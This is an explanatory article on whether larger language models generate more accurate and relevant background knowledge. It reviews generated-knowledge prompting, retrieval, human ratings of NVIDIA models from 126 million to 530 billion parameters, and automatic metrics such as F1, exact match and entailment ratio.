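# Do Larger Language Models Generate More Accurate and Relevant Knowledge? Evidence and Measurement

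## Asking a language model for background knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A language model can answer questions directly, but it can also write out background information on a subject, such as a sentence about the rules of golf or a list of the kings of Nepal. When the model writes this text from what it learned in training, to help with a question or a conversation, the text is called generated knowledge. The largest models are several thousand times the size of the smallest and cost more to run, so it matters whether they produce more accurate and relevant background text.

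### How facts get into a model

A language model's size is the number of parameters it has. Parameters are the adjustable values that determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, has 340 million parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion.

Developers set these numbers mainly through pretraining. They have the model predict missing or following words in an enormous body of text, and adjust the parameters so that the actual word becomes slightly more probable each time. A model that favours "Florence" after "Dante was born in" predicts better, so the fact ends up in the parameters as a by-product. Developers don't enter facts one by one, and the finished model contains no list of them that anyone could read. Pretraining rewards likely text, so it favours a true statement only when that statement is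 also the likely one. Most models then go through post-training, a second stage that refines their behaviour, often to reduce false statements.

A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed after training. Its users steer it only through the prompt, the text they give it as input. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of one particular task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, distinguished prompts by the number of worked examples in them. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt typically contains between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The parameters were identical in all three runs, so any score for what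 a model knows depends partly on the prompt.

### Writing the background first, then answering

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, split question answering into two steps. One test item was the claim that part of golf is trying to get more points than the other players. Given only the claim, the answering model wrongly answered yes, with a confidence that rounds to 1.00. In the two-step version, GPT-3 first wrote the background sentence "The player with the lowest score wins." With that sentence in front of the claim, the same model correctly answered no, again with a confidence of 1.00.

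GPT-3 was frozen here and worked from a few-shot prompt: an instruction, five hand-written pairs of question and background, then the new question. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the model background was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. The researchers avoided examples that simply gave the answer away. GPT-3 wrote several background sentences for each question (usually 20), and the answering model tried each of them in turn. The final answer followed this rule:

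$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{0 \le m \le M}\ p(a \mid q_m)$$

Here $q_0$ is the bare question, $q_m$ is the question with the $m$-th of $M$ background sentences in front of it, and $p(a \mid q_m)$ is the probability that the answering model gives to answer $a$. The rule picks the answer with the strongest support from any single sentence. It doesn't check whether that sentence is true, so a false sentence can decide the result if it leads the model to give an answer a high enough probability.

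The same scheme works without examples. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) used the instruction "Generate a background document to answer the given question", then prompted the model to answer using that document. The scheme also works in conversation. *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation* (Liu, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) prompted the same frozen model twice, testing sizes up to 530 billion parameters. If a user says they love pizza, the model first writes a sentence about what pizza is, then a reply that draws on it.

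Current models often do something similar unprompted, because their developers train them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It named the wrong man with reasoning switched off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When given meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king instead, so in this case the correct answer depended on the facts rather than on the extra text.

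False background has the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Some of that gap arises because both false facts and wrong answers are more common on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

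### The alternative: retrieval

Retrieval means fetching existing text from a database or the web instead of generating it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) popularized a version whose database was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. One program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's. A language model then writes the answer with those passages included in its input. This last step is the same as in the golf example, and only the source of the background text differs.

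A person can read a retrieved passage, see where it came from and replace it when the facts change, whereas a generated sentence comes with no source. But a database covers only what somebody put into it, and a fixed-length passage may be mostly about something other than the question. Retrieval also adds storage and running costs (*From Lookups to Lessons*, 2026).

Good performance with a search tool says little about performance from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored models on both, with these results for three of them:

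| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of search. However, the models rank quite differently in the two columns. Claude 4.5 Opus is far behind GPT-5 when answering from memory but comes within five points of it with search.

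### History: models as stores of facts, 2019 to 2021

Researchers were studying what models remember before the two-step scheme appeared. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave pretrained models, with no further training, sentences with one word missing, such as the name of Dante's birthplace. To answer correctly, a model had to rank the right word above some 21,000 others. BERT-large did this for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and for 74.5% of those involving one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. A version of BERT with a third of the parameters scored 31.1% overall, so size made little difference within that narrow range.

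Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that the result is a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model, because the test accepted only single-word answers and used one fixed wording per relation. They also warned that a right answer might only reflect words that often appear together. The test also did not allow for "I don't know" as a response, because some word always ranks first.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested a much wider range of sizes. As in a closed-book exam, the model had to answer questions without looking anything up. Between 220 million and 11 billion parameters, the score of Google's T5 models rose from 23.8% to 42.3% on TriviaQA and from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. The researchers had fine-tuned each model on questions and answers beforehand, rather than using it frozen.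 They checked by hand 150 answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and found that only 62% were genuine errors. Some of the others were correct but worded differently ("April 15th" for "April 15"). They also noticed that the model produced realistic-looking answers when its confidence was low.

A few months later, GPT-3 did well on the same kind of exam with its weights frozen. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that models had trouble both remembering details and using what they remembered, and suggested asking them to recall the relevant knowledge explicitly. The golf experiment used this approach later that year.

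### Four questions that can have different answers

"Are larger models better at this?" bundles together several questions:

1. Does a larger model know more facts?
2. Is a larger share of what it states true?
3. Is what it states more relevant?
4. Does it decline when it does not know?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it knows. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It counts as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and from both directions (such as "Who played at the Boardwalk club?" and "Where did Oasis play?"). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The strongest models tested had stored 95–98% of the facts,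 but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Facts that seldom appear in training text were harder to recall.

Correctness here means that the statements in a text are true; some papers call it factuality. Relevance means that the text bears on the question or conversation at hand. A text can have one without the other. For the golf question, "golf balls have dimples" is true but useless, while "the player with the highest score wins" is relevant but false. Definitions vary a little between studies. For instance, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, define factuality as whether external evidence can verify the information, so a true statement does not count as factual if nobody finds the evidence.

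A language model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. It fabricates when it instead presents as fact a false statement with no basis in any source, which many papers call hallucination or confabulation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Despite its size of some 600 billion parameters, the model did not abstain and gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

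Invented counts show how this can distort a comparison. Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 10 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 40% | 44% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 38% | 83% |

The larger model gives twice as many right answers, and a slightly larger share of what it states is true. It also gives 20 more false answers, because it guesses on nearly every question it lacks the knowledge to answer. The bottom row shows the hallucination rate as *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it. The paper's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which would put both models at −10. The larger model would look clearly better if judged only by right answers, but much worse if judged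 only by hallucination rate.

Real models show the same pattern. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are nearly the same size, each described 38.80% of the test's subjects correctly. Their hallucination rates, meaning the share of all responses that were false, were 30.00% for Llama and 58.67% for Gemma. Llama abstained more often. Evidently, models of similar size and knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer.

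People can mark the answers for such a table, but they are slow. Many studies instead use a grader model, a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it right, wrong or not attempted. For longer texts without a reference answer, researchers often use an entailment model, which classifies whether a piece of evidence supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Automatic graders can be consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of labels. However, those were short answers with one correct solution, and two graders can agree and both be wrong. A paragraph of background text is harder to mark because it may mix true, false and irrelevant sentences.

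## Human ratings of models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters

In a 2022 study of conversation, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had frozen models of four sizes write background text and asked people to rate it. The models had 126 million, 357 million, 1.3 billion and 530 billion parameters. Raters gave the larger models much better marks for correctness and slightly better marks for relevance. The largest model was Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint project of Microsoft and NVIDIA. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes it as the largest single language model of its type.

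### How the models got their examples

The conversations came from two public collections. In Wizard of Wikipedia, which covers 1,365 topics, one speaker draws on sentences from Wikipedia. In Wizard of Internet, one speaker draws on the whole web. The researchers used about 70,000 samples from Wizard of Wikipedia as a database of examples. Each sample contains a topic, the conversation so far, a background sentence and the reply that followed.

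For each test conversation, the method works like this:

1. A small separate model, the encoder, turns the topic and the conversation so far into a list of numbers. It does the same for every sample in the database.
2. A program scores the similarity of each sample to the current conversation by taking the dot product of the two lists: it multiplies them position by position and adds up the results.
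3. The ten most similar samples go into the prompt, one per line. Each line has the last message in brackets, then the topic, an arrow and the background sentence.
4. The final line has the current message, the topic and an arrow, with nothing after it. The language model continues from there by greedy decoding, which means that it always picks the most probable next word.
5. The researchers keep the text up to the first line break. Beyond that point, the model would start making up another example.

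The similarity score in step 2 is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d_i) = E(t + h)^{\top} E(t_i + h_i)$$

where $q$ is the current conversation, with topic $t$ and history $h$, $d_i$ is the $i$-th sample in the database, with topic $t_i$ and history $h_i$, and $E$ is the encoder.

Greedy decoding produces the same sentence every time, so random word choice does not affect the comparison. But every example in the prompt ends with a statement of fact, which pushes all four models to state something. The ratings therefore don't measure whether the models would otherwise admit ignorance when they don't know a fact.

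The topic gave even the smallest model a strong hint about what would be relevant. In the Wikipedia conversations, it was usually the title of the article that the human speaker had used for that reply, and in the internet conversations, it was what the speaker had typed into a search engine. Without the topic, the 357-million-parameter model's F1 score on subjects missing from the database fell from 22.0 to 14.2. F1 measures how many words a text shares with a reference text, which here was the sentence the human speaker used.

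In one test conversation, a parent who had been breathing helium from party balloons asked about long-term risks. The 357-million-parameter model named shortness of breath, and the 1.3-billion model added chest tightness and coughing. The 530-billion model wrote that high concentrations can cause asphyxiation through lack of oxygen, which is the real danger. In another, somebody asked about the wavelengths of purple light. The 357-million model wrote that purple combines red and blue, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

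### What the raters saw

Liu and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and required an approval rating above 95% and more than 1,000 accepted jobs. Workers rated ten cases at a time, including one very easy control case, and the ratings of anyone who got it wrong were discarded. The researchers drew 90 random cases for each model in each set of conversations.

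Raters judged relevance and correctness in separate tasks. For relevance, they saw the topic, the conversation and the generated sentence, and gave a score from 1 (not relevant at all) to 4 (highly relevant). For correctness, they saw only the topic and the sentence, and gave a 4 if the sentence was all correct, a 3 if at least half of it was, a 2 if less than half was, and a 1 if it was completely incorrect.

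The paper's main text mentions only the topic and the sentence, but the rating form in its appendix also gave the correctness raters a few related, correct sentences for reference. This makes their ratings more trustworthy than unaided impressions. However, a few sentences cannot cover every detail a model might mention, and the form had no instruction to look anything up, although a different form, for comparing whole replies, included an instruction to check the internet when unsure. Where the reference sentences didn't help, raters had to rely on what they knew or on how the sentence sounded, and confident wording can sway people.

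The researchers also calculated a combined score for each sentence:

$$\text{combined} = \min(\text{relevance},\ \text{correctness})$$

The combined score is the lower of the two marks, so a high mark for one quality can't make up for a low mark for the other. A rater might give "golf balls have dimples" a 4 for correctness and a 1 for relevance to the question about scoring in golf. The average would be 2.5, but the combined score is 1.

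### The ratings by size

The table gives the average ratings. Topics are "familiar" if they also occur in the database of examples and "new" if they don't. Only 5.76% of the internet topics occur in the database. The models' pretraining data may well have covered the new topics, though.

| Topics | Mark | 126 million | 357 million | 1.3 billion | 530 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Relevance | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.88 |
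| Familiar | Correctness | 3.71 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| Familiar | Combined | 3.59 | 3.69 | 3.72 | 3.84 |
| New | Relevance | 3.80 | 3.84 | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| New | Correctness | 3.19 | 3.56 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| New | Combined | 3.12 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.87 |
| Internet | Relevance | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Internet | Correctness | 2.93 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.84 |
| Internet | Combined | 2.83 | 3.21 | 3.38 | 3.70 |

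Every rating rises with each increase in model size. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report a correctness gain of "up to 10%", which understates the gain across the whole range. On internet topics, correctness rose from 2.93 for the smallest model to 3.84 for the largest, or 31%, and on new topics it rose 24%. The 10% figure matches only the last step, from 1.3 to 530 billion parameters, where correctness on internet topics rose from 3.51 to 3.84, or 9.4%.

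Percentage gains are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, and relevance had less room to rise because it was high from the start. Comparing how far the models fell short of the maximum score is fairer. Between the smallest and the largest model, the shortfall in correctness shrank by 85% on familiar and internet topics and by 93% on new ones, while the shortfall in relevance shrank by 50–61%. So size helped correctness more than relevance, even allowing for relevance's higher starting score.

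### How many sentences were fully correct?

Liu and colleagues took the 530-billion-parameter model's average of 3.94 on new topics to mean that about 95% of its sentences were all correct. The arithmetic roughly supports this. An average of 3.94 across 90 whole-number marks requires a total of 355 out of 360, so the raters took off five points in all. If five sentences lost one point each, 85 of the 90 (94%) were fully correct. If one sentence lost three points and another lost two, 88 (98%) were. The researchers' figure is at the low end of this range, which fits the case where every flawed sentence was at least half right.

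Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding. With 85 correct sentences out of 90, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 88% to 98%. With 88 correct, it is about 92% to 99%.

This calculation assumes one rating per sentence. The paper does not give the number of ratings, but its averages suggest there was one per sentence. Each average would then come from 90 whole numbers, and such an average can never round to a figure with a 5 in the second decimal place. None of the 36 averages in the table has a 5 there. With two ratings per sentence, about two such figures would be expected, and with three ratings, about three.

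The same method shows how little an average reveals about the smaller models:

| Model size | New topics: points lost | New topics: fully correct | Internet topics: points lost | Internet topics: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 73 | 19–72% | 96 | 0–64% |
| 357 million | 40 | 56–84% | 64 | 29–76% |
| 1.3 billion | 25 | 72–90% | 44 | 51–83% |
| 530 billion | 5 | 94–98% | 14 | 84–94% |

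An average of 3.19 could mean that most of the smallest model's sentences were slightly wrong, or that about a quarter were completely wrong and nearly all the rest were correct. However the ratings were distributed, the largest model wrote more fully correct sentences than any smaller model, because its range lies above each of theirs on both sets of topics.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers compared the correctness of each larger model with that of the smallest, and all three larger models were significantly better on new and internet topics. They did not report a test between the models with 1.3 and 530 billion parameters, but the gap between those two exceeds two standard errors on both new and internet topics, even if the marks were spread in the way that leaves the most room for chance. On familiar topics the gap is only five points across 90 sentences,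 which chance could easily produce. The gains in relevance are also less certain. On new and internet topics, the difference between the smallest and largest models may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how the marks were spread.

On new topics, the 530-billion-parameter model lost seven points for relevance, five for correctness and twelve on the combined score, which counts only the lower of a sentence's two marks. Since twelve is the sum of seven and five, no sentence lost points for both. Every sentence with a factual error therefore got full marks for relevance, so a reader could not have spotted these errors by noticing that the sentence was off the subject.

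### How far to trust the marks

The correctness scale is coarse because a mark of 3 covers everything from a sentence that is half wrong to one with a single false detail, and that detail may be the most important part. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), by Lee, Ping and colleagues, gives an example from a 530-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA, which wrote that the film *The Best of Me* is based on a novel by Gayle Forman. The novelist was Nicholas Sparks. A rater could reasonably give the sentence a 3 because most of it is right, but a reader who wanted to know the author would get the wrong name.

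If each sentence had only one rating, it is also impossible to measure how often raters agree. Lee and colleagues found some reason for concern when they had two crowd workers and one of the paper's authors check 200 pieces of generated text against Wikipedia. The author spent much longer on the task. An automatic score based on an entailment model had a correlation of 0.81 with the author's verdicts, but only 0.47 with the majority verdict of all three people. The majority can differ from the author only where both crowd workers disagreed with the author, so this must have happened fairly often. The comparison is imperfect because these workers came from another website and did a harder task without a short list of reference sentences, and because an author of the paper is not a neutral judge.

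Careless ratings, if spread evenly over all models, would shrink the measured differences between model sizes, so the true gain could be larger than the reported one. If raters favoured fluent sentences, and larger models write more fluently, the reported gain would be too large. The reference sentences reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### Compared with retrieval

Liu and colleagues gave the same conversations to a 110-million-parameter retrieval program that they had fine-tuned on the Wikipedia conversations. It scored 3.39 for relevance on familiar topics, 3.38 on new ones and 2.79 on internet topics. For the helium question, it returned a sentence about babies born at full term.

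The researchers gave every retrieved sentence a 4 for correctness without having anyone rate it, because they assumed everything in the database was correct. The combined score for retrieval is therefore its relevance score. Any errors in the database would make that score too high and bias the comparison against the language models.

Despite that, the smallest language model had a higher combined score than retrieval on familiar topics (3.59 against 3.39). The two were about equal on internet topics (2.83 against 2.79), and the model scored lower on new topics (3.12 against 3.38), where its many errors outweighed its better relevance. The 357-million-parameter model scored higher than retrieval on all three, although its lead on new topics could have been due to chance. For models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the lead was significant on all three.

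The retrieval program was a fairly weak baseline, however. It returned only its single best match, and for the internet conversations it could search only Wikipedia. It also stayed the same size while the language models grew more than 4,000-fold. The result is good evidence that generated background can be more relevant than retrieved background, but weak evidence about modern search tools.

The comparison also shows why human ratings were useful. On new topics, the smallest language model had a higher F1 than retrieval (20.15 against 18.24) but a lower combined score from the raters, because F1 counts shared words and did not penalise the model's false statements enough.

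### Size against the choice of examples

Better examples in the prompt might do the same job as a larger model. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the ten examples: at random, by similarity to the current conversation, and by ease of reading, which meant taking the samples whose text a model called GPT-2 found most predictable. They compared the results by F1:

| Model size | Examples | Familiar topics | New topics |
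|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | Random | 16.37 | 16.42 |
| 126 million | Easy to read | 17.83 | 18.44 |
| 126 million | Similar | 31.55 | 20.15 |
| 357 million | Similar | 33.16 | 21.98 |
| 1.3 billion | Similar | 34.52 | 23.65 |
| 530 billion | Similar | 35.73 | 29.40 |

On familiar topics, the choice of examples mattered far more than model size. Replacing random examples with similar ones added 15.2 points to the smallest model's score, while increasing the model's size to 530 billion parameters added only another 4.2. On new topics, model size mattered more. Similar examples added 3.7 points, and the increase in size added 9.3.

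Model size probably made a bigger difference on new topics because the facts had to come from the model's parameters. For a familiar topic, the examples all came from earlier conversations on that topic, so the prompt often already contained the relevant facts, and a small model could do well by copying or rewording them. Retrieval from the stored sentences alone scored 24.86 on familiar topics, which shows that many of them were close to the reference text. For a new topic, the ten examples came from ten different topics, so they could show the model what kind of sentence to write but not provide the facts.

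The human ratings fit this explanation. The smallest model's correctness fell from 3.71 on familiar topics to 3.19 on new ones and 2.93 on internet topics, as the examples became less helpful. The largest model's correctness hardly changed, at 3.96, 3.94 and 3.84. A very large model therefore improves correctness mainly when closely related examples are unavailable.

This evidence is weaker than the ratings because F1 measures overlap with one reference sentence, and a model can write something true and relevant in different words. Human raters did not score sentences written from random examples. At 357 million parameters, similar examples raised F1 by 14.4 points over random ones on familiar topics and by 2.2 on new ones, slightly less than at 126 million. The researchers tested random examples only on these two models, the smallest, so it is unknown whether the 530-billion-parameter model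 needs similar examples.

Adding more examples barely changed the scores of the 357-million-parameter model. The scores began to drop slightly beyond ten examples, perhaps because the extra ones were less similar to the conversation.

### Did better background lead to better replies?

Each model wrote a background sentence and then, given a second prompt, a reply. The second prompt contained 20 examples, chosen at random from samples in which the background sentence accounted for 60–90% of the reply's words. Raters compared replies from two models and chose which was more relevant, which was more engaging and which was more knowledgeable, or called a tie.

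Raters favored the larger model more often than the smaller one in all 18 size comparisons, which covered two steps in size, three sets of topics and three questions. The widest gap was on internet topics, where raters found the 530-billion model's reply more knowledgeable in 56.7% of cases and the 1.3-billion model's in 38.9%. With 90 pairs of replies, even that gap could be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across the three sets of topics, raters found the 530-billion model's reply more relevant in 145 pairs of replies and less relevant in 110, a result that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

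We cannot tell from these ratings how much of the improvement came from the background, because the same model wrote both the background and the reply, and a larger model may simply be better at conversation. Liu and colleagues tested the background step separately at 357 million parameters by having the model reply without first writing a background sentence. On new topics, the overlap between the reply and the human speaker's background sentence was 11.34 without the step and 16.57 with it. With the step, the 530-billion model reached 25.39. The larger models copied slightly less of their own background. In the 530-billion model's replies, 44% of the words also appeared in its background sentence, compared with 50% at 357 million.

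### Did the four models differ only in size?

If the larger models had also learned from better text, the ratings would not isolate the effect of size. Liu and colleagues do not describe their models' training text. In a related NVIDIA paper, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues used models of the same four sizes and one of 8.3 billion parameters, and they state that all five learned from the same English text, drawn from 15 datasets. Lee and colleagues also report a single body of training text for models of these five sizes. The models in the dialogue study are very probably the same ones Wang and colleagues used, since four researchers worked on both studies.

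Using the same body of training text rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but models trained on the same text can still process different amounts of it. The design also changed with the parameter count. Wang and colleagues list 12 layers for the smallest model and 105 for the largest.

Wang and colleagues measured how toxic these models' output could become, and the scores were almost identical at every size (0.56 or 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). They concluded that toxicity comes from the training text and not from the size of the model. Correctness evidently does depend on size, since average accuracy on nine language tests rose from 46.7% to 64.6% as models trained on the same text got larger. Results with other models are less uniform, and Chen and colleagues later reported a contrary result on size.

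Another weakness is the uneven spacing of the model sizes. The second and third models are each about three times as large as the one before, but the fourth is about 400 times as large as the third. On new topics, correctness rose by 0.53 over the first tenfold increase in size and by only 0.22 over the next 400-fold increase. This could mean that added size helps less as models grow, or just that the ratings were nearing the maximum of 4.

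Lee and colleagues had models continue the beginning of a text and measured the share of names of people, places and the like that did not appear in the matching Wikipedia article. With greedy decoding and factual openings, this share was 39.9% at 1.3 billion parameters, 28.1% at 8.3 billion and 20.9% at 530 billion. About 60% of the improvement came between 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, and the rest came with a further 64-fold increase in size.

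The raters' near-perfect mark of 3.94 applies to a single encyclopedia-style sentence on a topic that the prompt had already named. The 20.9% figure comes from models that continued a text freely, without ten examples to follow, and the largest still produced many names that the Wikipedia article did not support. Some names missing from the article are still correct, so 20.9% is not an error rate.

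## Automatic comparison with reference texts

Human ratings are slow to collect, but a program can score thousands of texts in minutes if it has reference texts to compare them with. The simplest programs count shared words. More complex ones compare names or estimate whether the reference supports the model's text. Researchers have used all of these scores to measure correctness, but the scores measure resemblance to a reference, which can differ between two models for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

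### Counting shared words

Unigram F1 treats each text as an unordered collection of single words. If the model's text has $n$ words, the reference has $r$ words and the two share $s$ words, then

$$P = \frac{s}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{s}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{n+r}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the model adds words that the reference lacks, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves out words that the reference has. When a question has several references, evaluators usually keep the best score, as *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) does.

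Suppose the reference is "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" and a model writes "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899". Six of the seven words match, so $F_1$ is 6/7, or about 0.86, although the sentence is false. (Some programs ignore "the" and "a", which makes it 0.83.) "Builders finished Paris's best-known landmark during 1889" is true but scores only 0.14 because "1889" is the only word it shares with the reference. $F_1$ gives every word equal weight, so a wrong date lowers the score no more than a mismatch on "was" would.

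BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR counts synonyms and other forms of the same word as matches. A wrong date lowers any of these scores only slightly.

Correct answers also lose points for extra words. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the answer "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of only 0.40 when the reference answer is "Sweden". The same paper tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations, using three different prompts. Its average F1 was 18.7 with one prompt and 52.9 with another that asked for terse answers, and the paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness. A comparison of model sizes could easily mislead for the same reason if one model is wordier than the others. The NVIDIA dialogue study was less vulnerable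 to this problem than most, because its prompts showed every model the same style of sentence.

Averages over many answers are more reliable than single scores. *CUS-QA* (2025), a collection of questions about local knowledge, compared whole systems and found correlations above 0.85 between human judgements of correctness and BLEU or ROUGE-L. Many of its answers contained names, which leave little room for rewording. The correlations were substantially lower for questions about images. In the dialogue study by Liu and colleagues, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR likewise rose with every increase in model size, as did F1 and the human ratings.

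### Exact match for short answers

The traditional method for scoring short answers is exact match. An answer counts as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers automatic comparison rejects. They gave 301 web queries from Natural Questions to 12 systems. Ten systems used retrieved passages, and the other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT without retrieval, prompted with either no examples or 64. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged every answer without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, and a third person settled those.

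The table shows four of the 12 systems. The last column follows from the exact-match and human figures.

| System | Exact match | F1 | Right according to people | Right answers that exact match rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% | 55% |
| DPR (retrieval) | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% | 22% |
| EMDR² (retrieval) | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% | 27% |

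Exact match underrated some systems more than others, which changed their ranking. InstructGPT with examples came second to last under exact match but first when people judged the answers. Adding the examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its true accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from writing answers in the expected form.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Half expressed a reference answer in different words, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". About a fifth answered questions for which the reference listed only some of many acceptable answers. Another 15% were more or less specific than the reference ("1960" for "July 4, 1960"). The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the references. One reference named the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico,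 while the model had correctly answered Mestizos.

Exact match can even make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2 the same questions from DROP, a reading test in which most answers are numbers:

| Marking method | Qwen 2, 7 billion | Qwen 2, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18.1 | 13.9 |
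| F1 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| Grader model (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 48.5 | 78.3 |

The grader came from the same family as the models it marked, but graders built on Llama and Mistral models also put the larger model well ahead. An answer can fail an exact match because of a very small difference in form. In the same study, "93.5%" was marked wrong because the reference was "93.5". The models were given the relevant passage, so these scores don't measure memory, but answers from memory have the same marking problem.

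Ho and colleagues also had people judge 1,288 answers. These judgements had a correlation of 0.22 with exact match, 0.40 with F1 and 0.85 with the best grader model. The judges were two of the paper's authors, and each answer had one judge.

### Names and entailment

A model that writes freely has no single expected answer to match. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* instead used Wikipedia articles as references, with two scores. One, the share of names missing from the matching article, is called the named-entity error:

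$$\text{named-entity error} = \frac{\text{names in the text that are absent from the article}}{\text{all names in the text}}$$

Part of a name is enough for a match, so "Obama" counts if the article has "Barack Hussein Obama II".

The other score is the entailment ratio:

$$\text{entailment ratio} = \frac{\text{texts that the reference supports}}{\text{all texts}}$$

To calculate the ratio, a program uses two similarity measures to pick the article sentences closest to the model's text, and an entailment model then checks whether those sentences support the text. If they don't address it, the text counts as unsupported, so a ratio of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% is false.

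Lee and colleagues had their models continue 16,000 opening sentences, half of them true and half false. The sentences came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose contributors reworded or altered statements from Wikipedia. Before scoring, the researchers removed questions, first-person remarks, and continuations with no names, because these rarely contain a fact to check.

They ran every model once with greedy decoding and once with nucleus sampling. In nucleus sampling, the model doesn't always take the top candidate for the next word but draws at random from the likeliest ones, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. These are the results for true openings:

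| Model size | Named-entity error, greedy | Named-entity error, sampling | Entailment ratio, greedy | Entailment ratio, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 7.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 11.8% |

Larger models did better on both scores, with one exception: under greedy decoding, the entailment ratio dipped between 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

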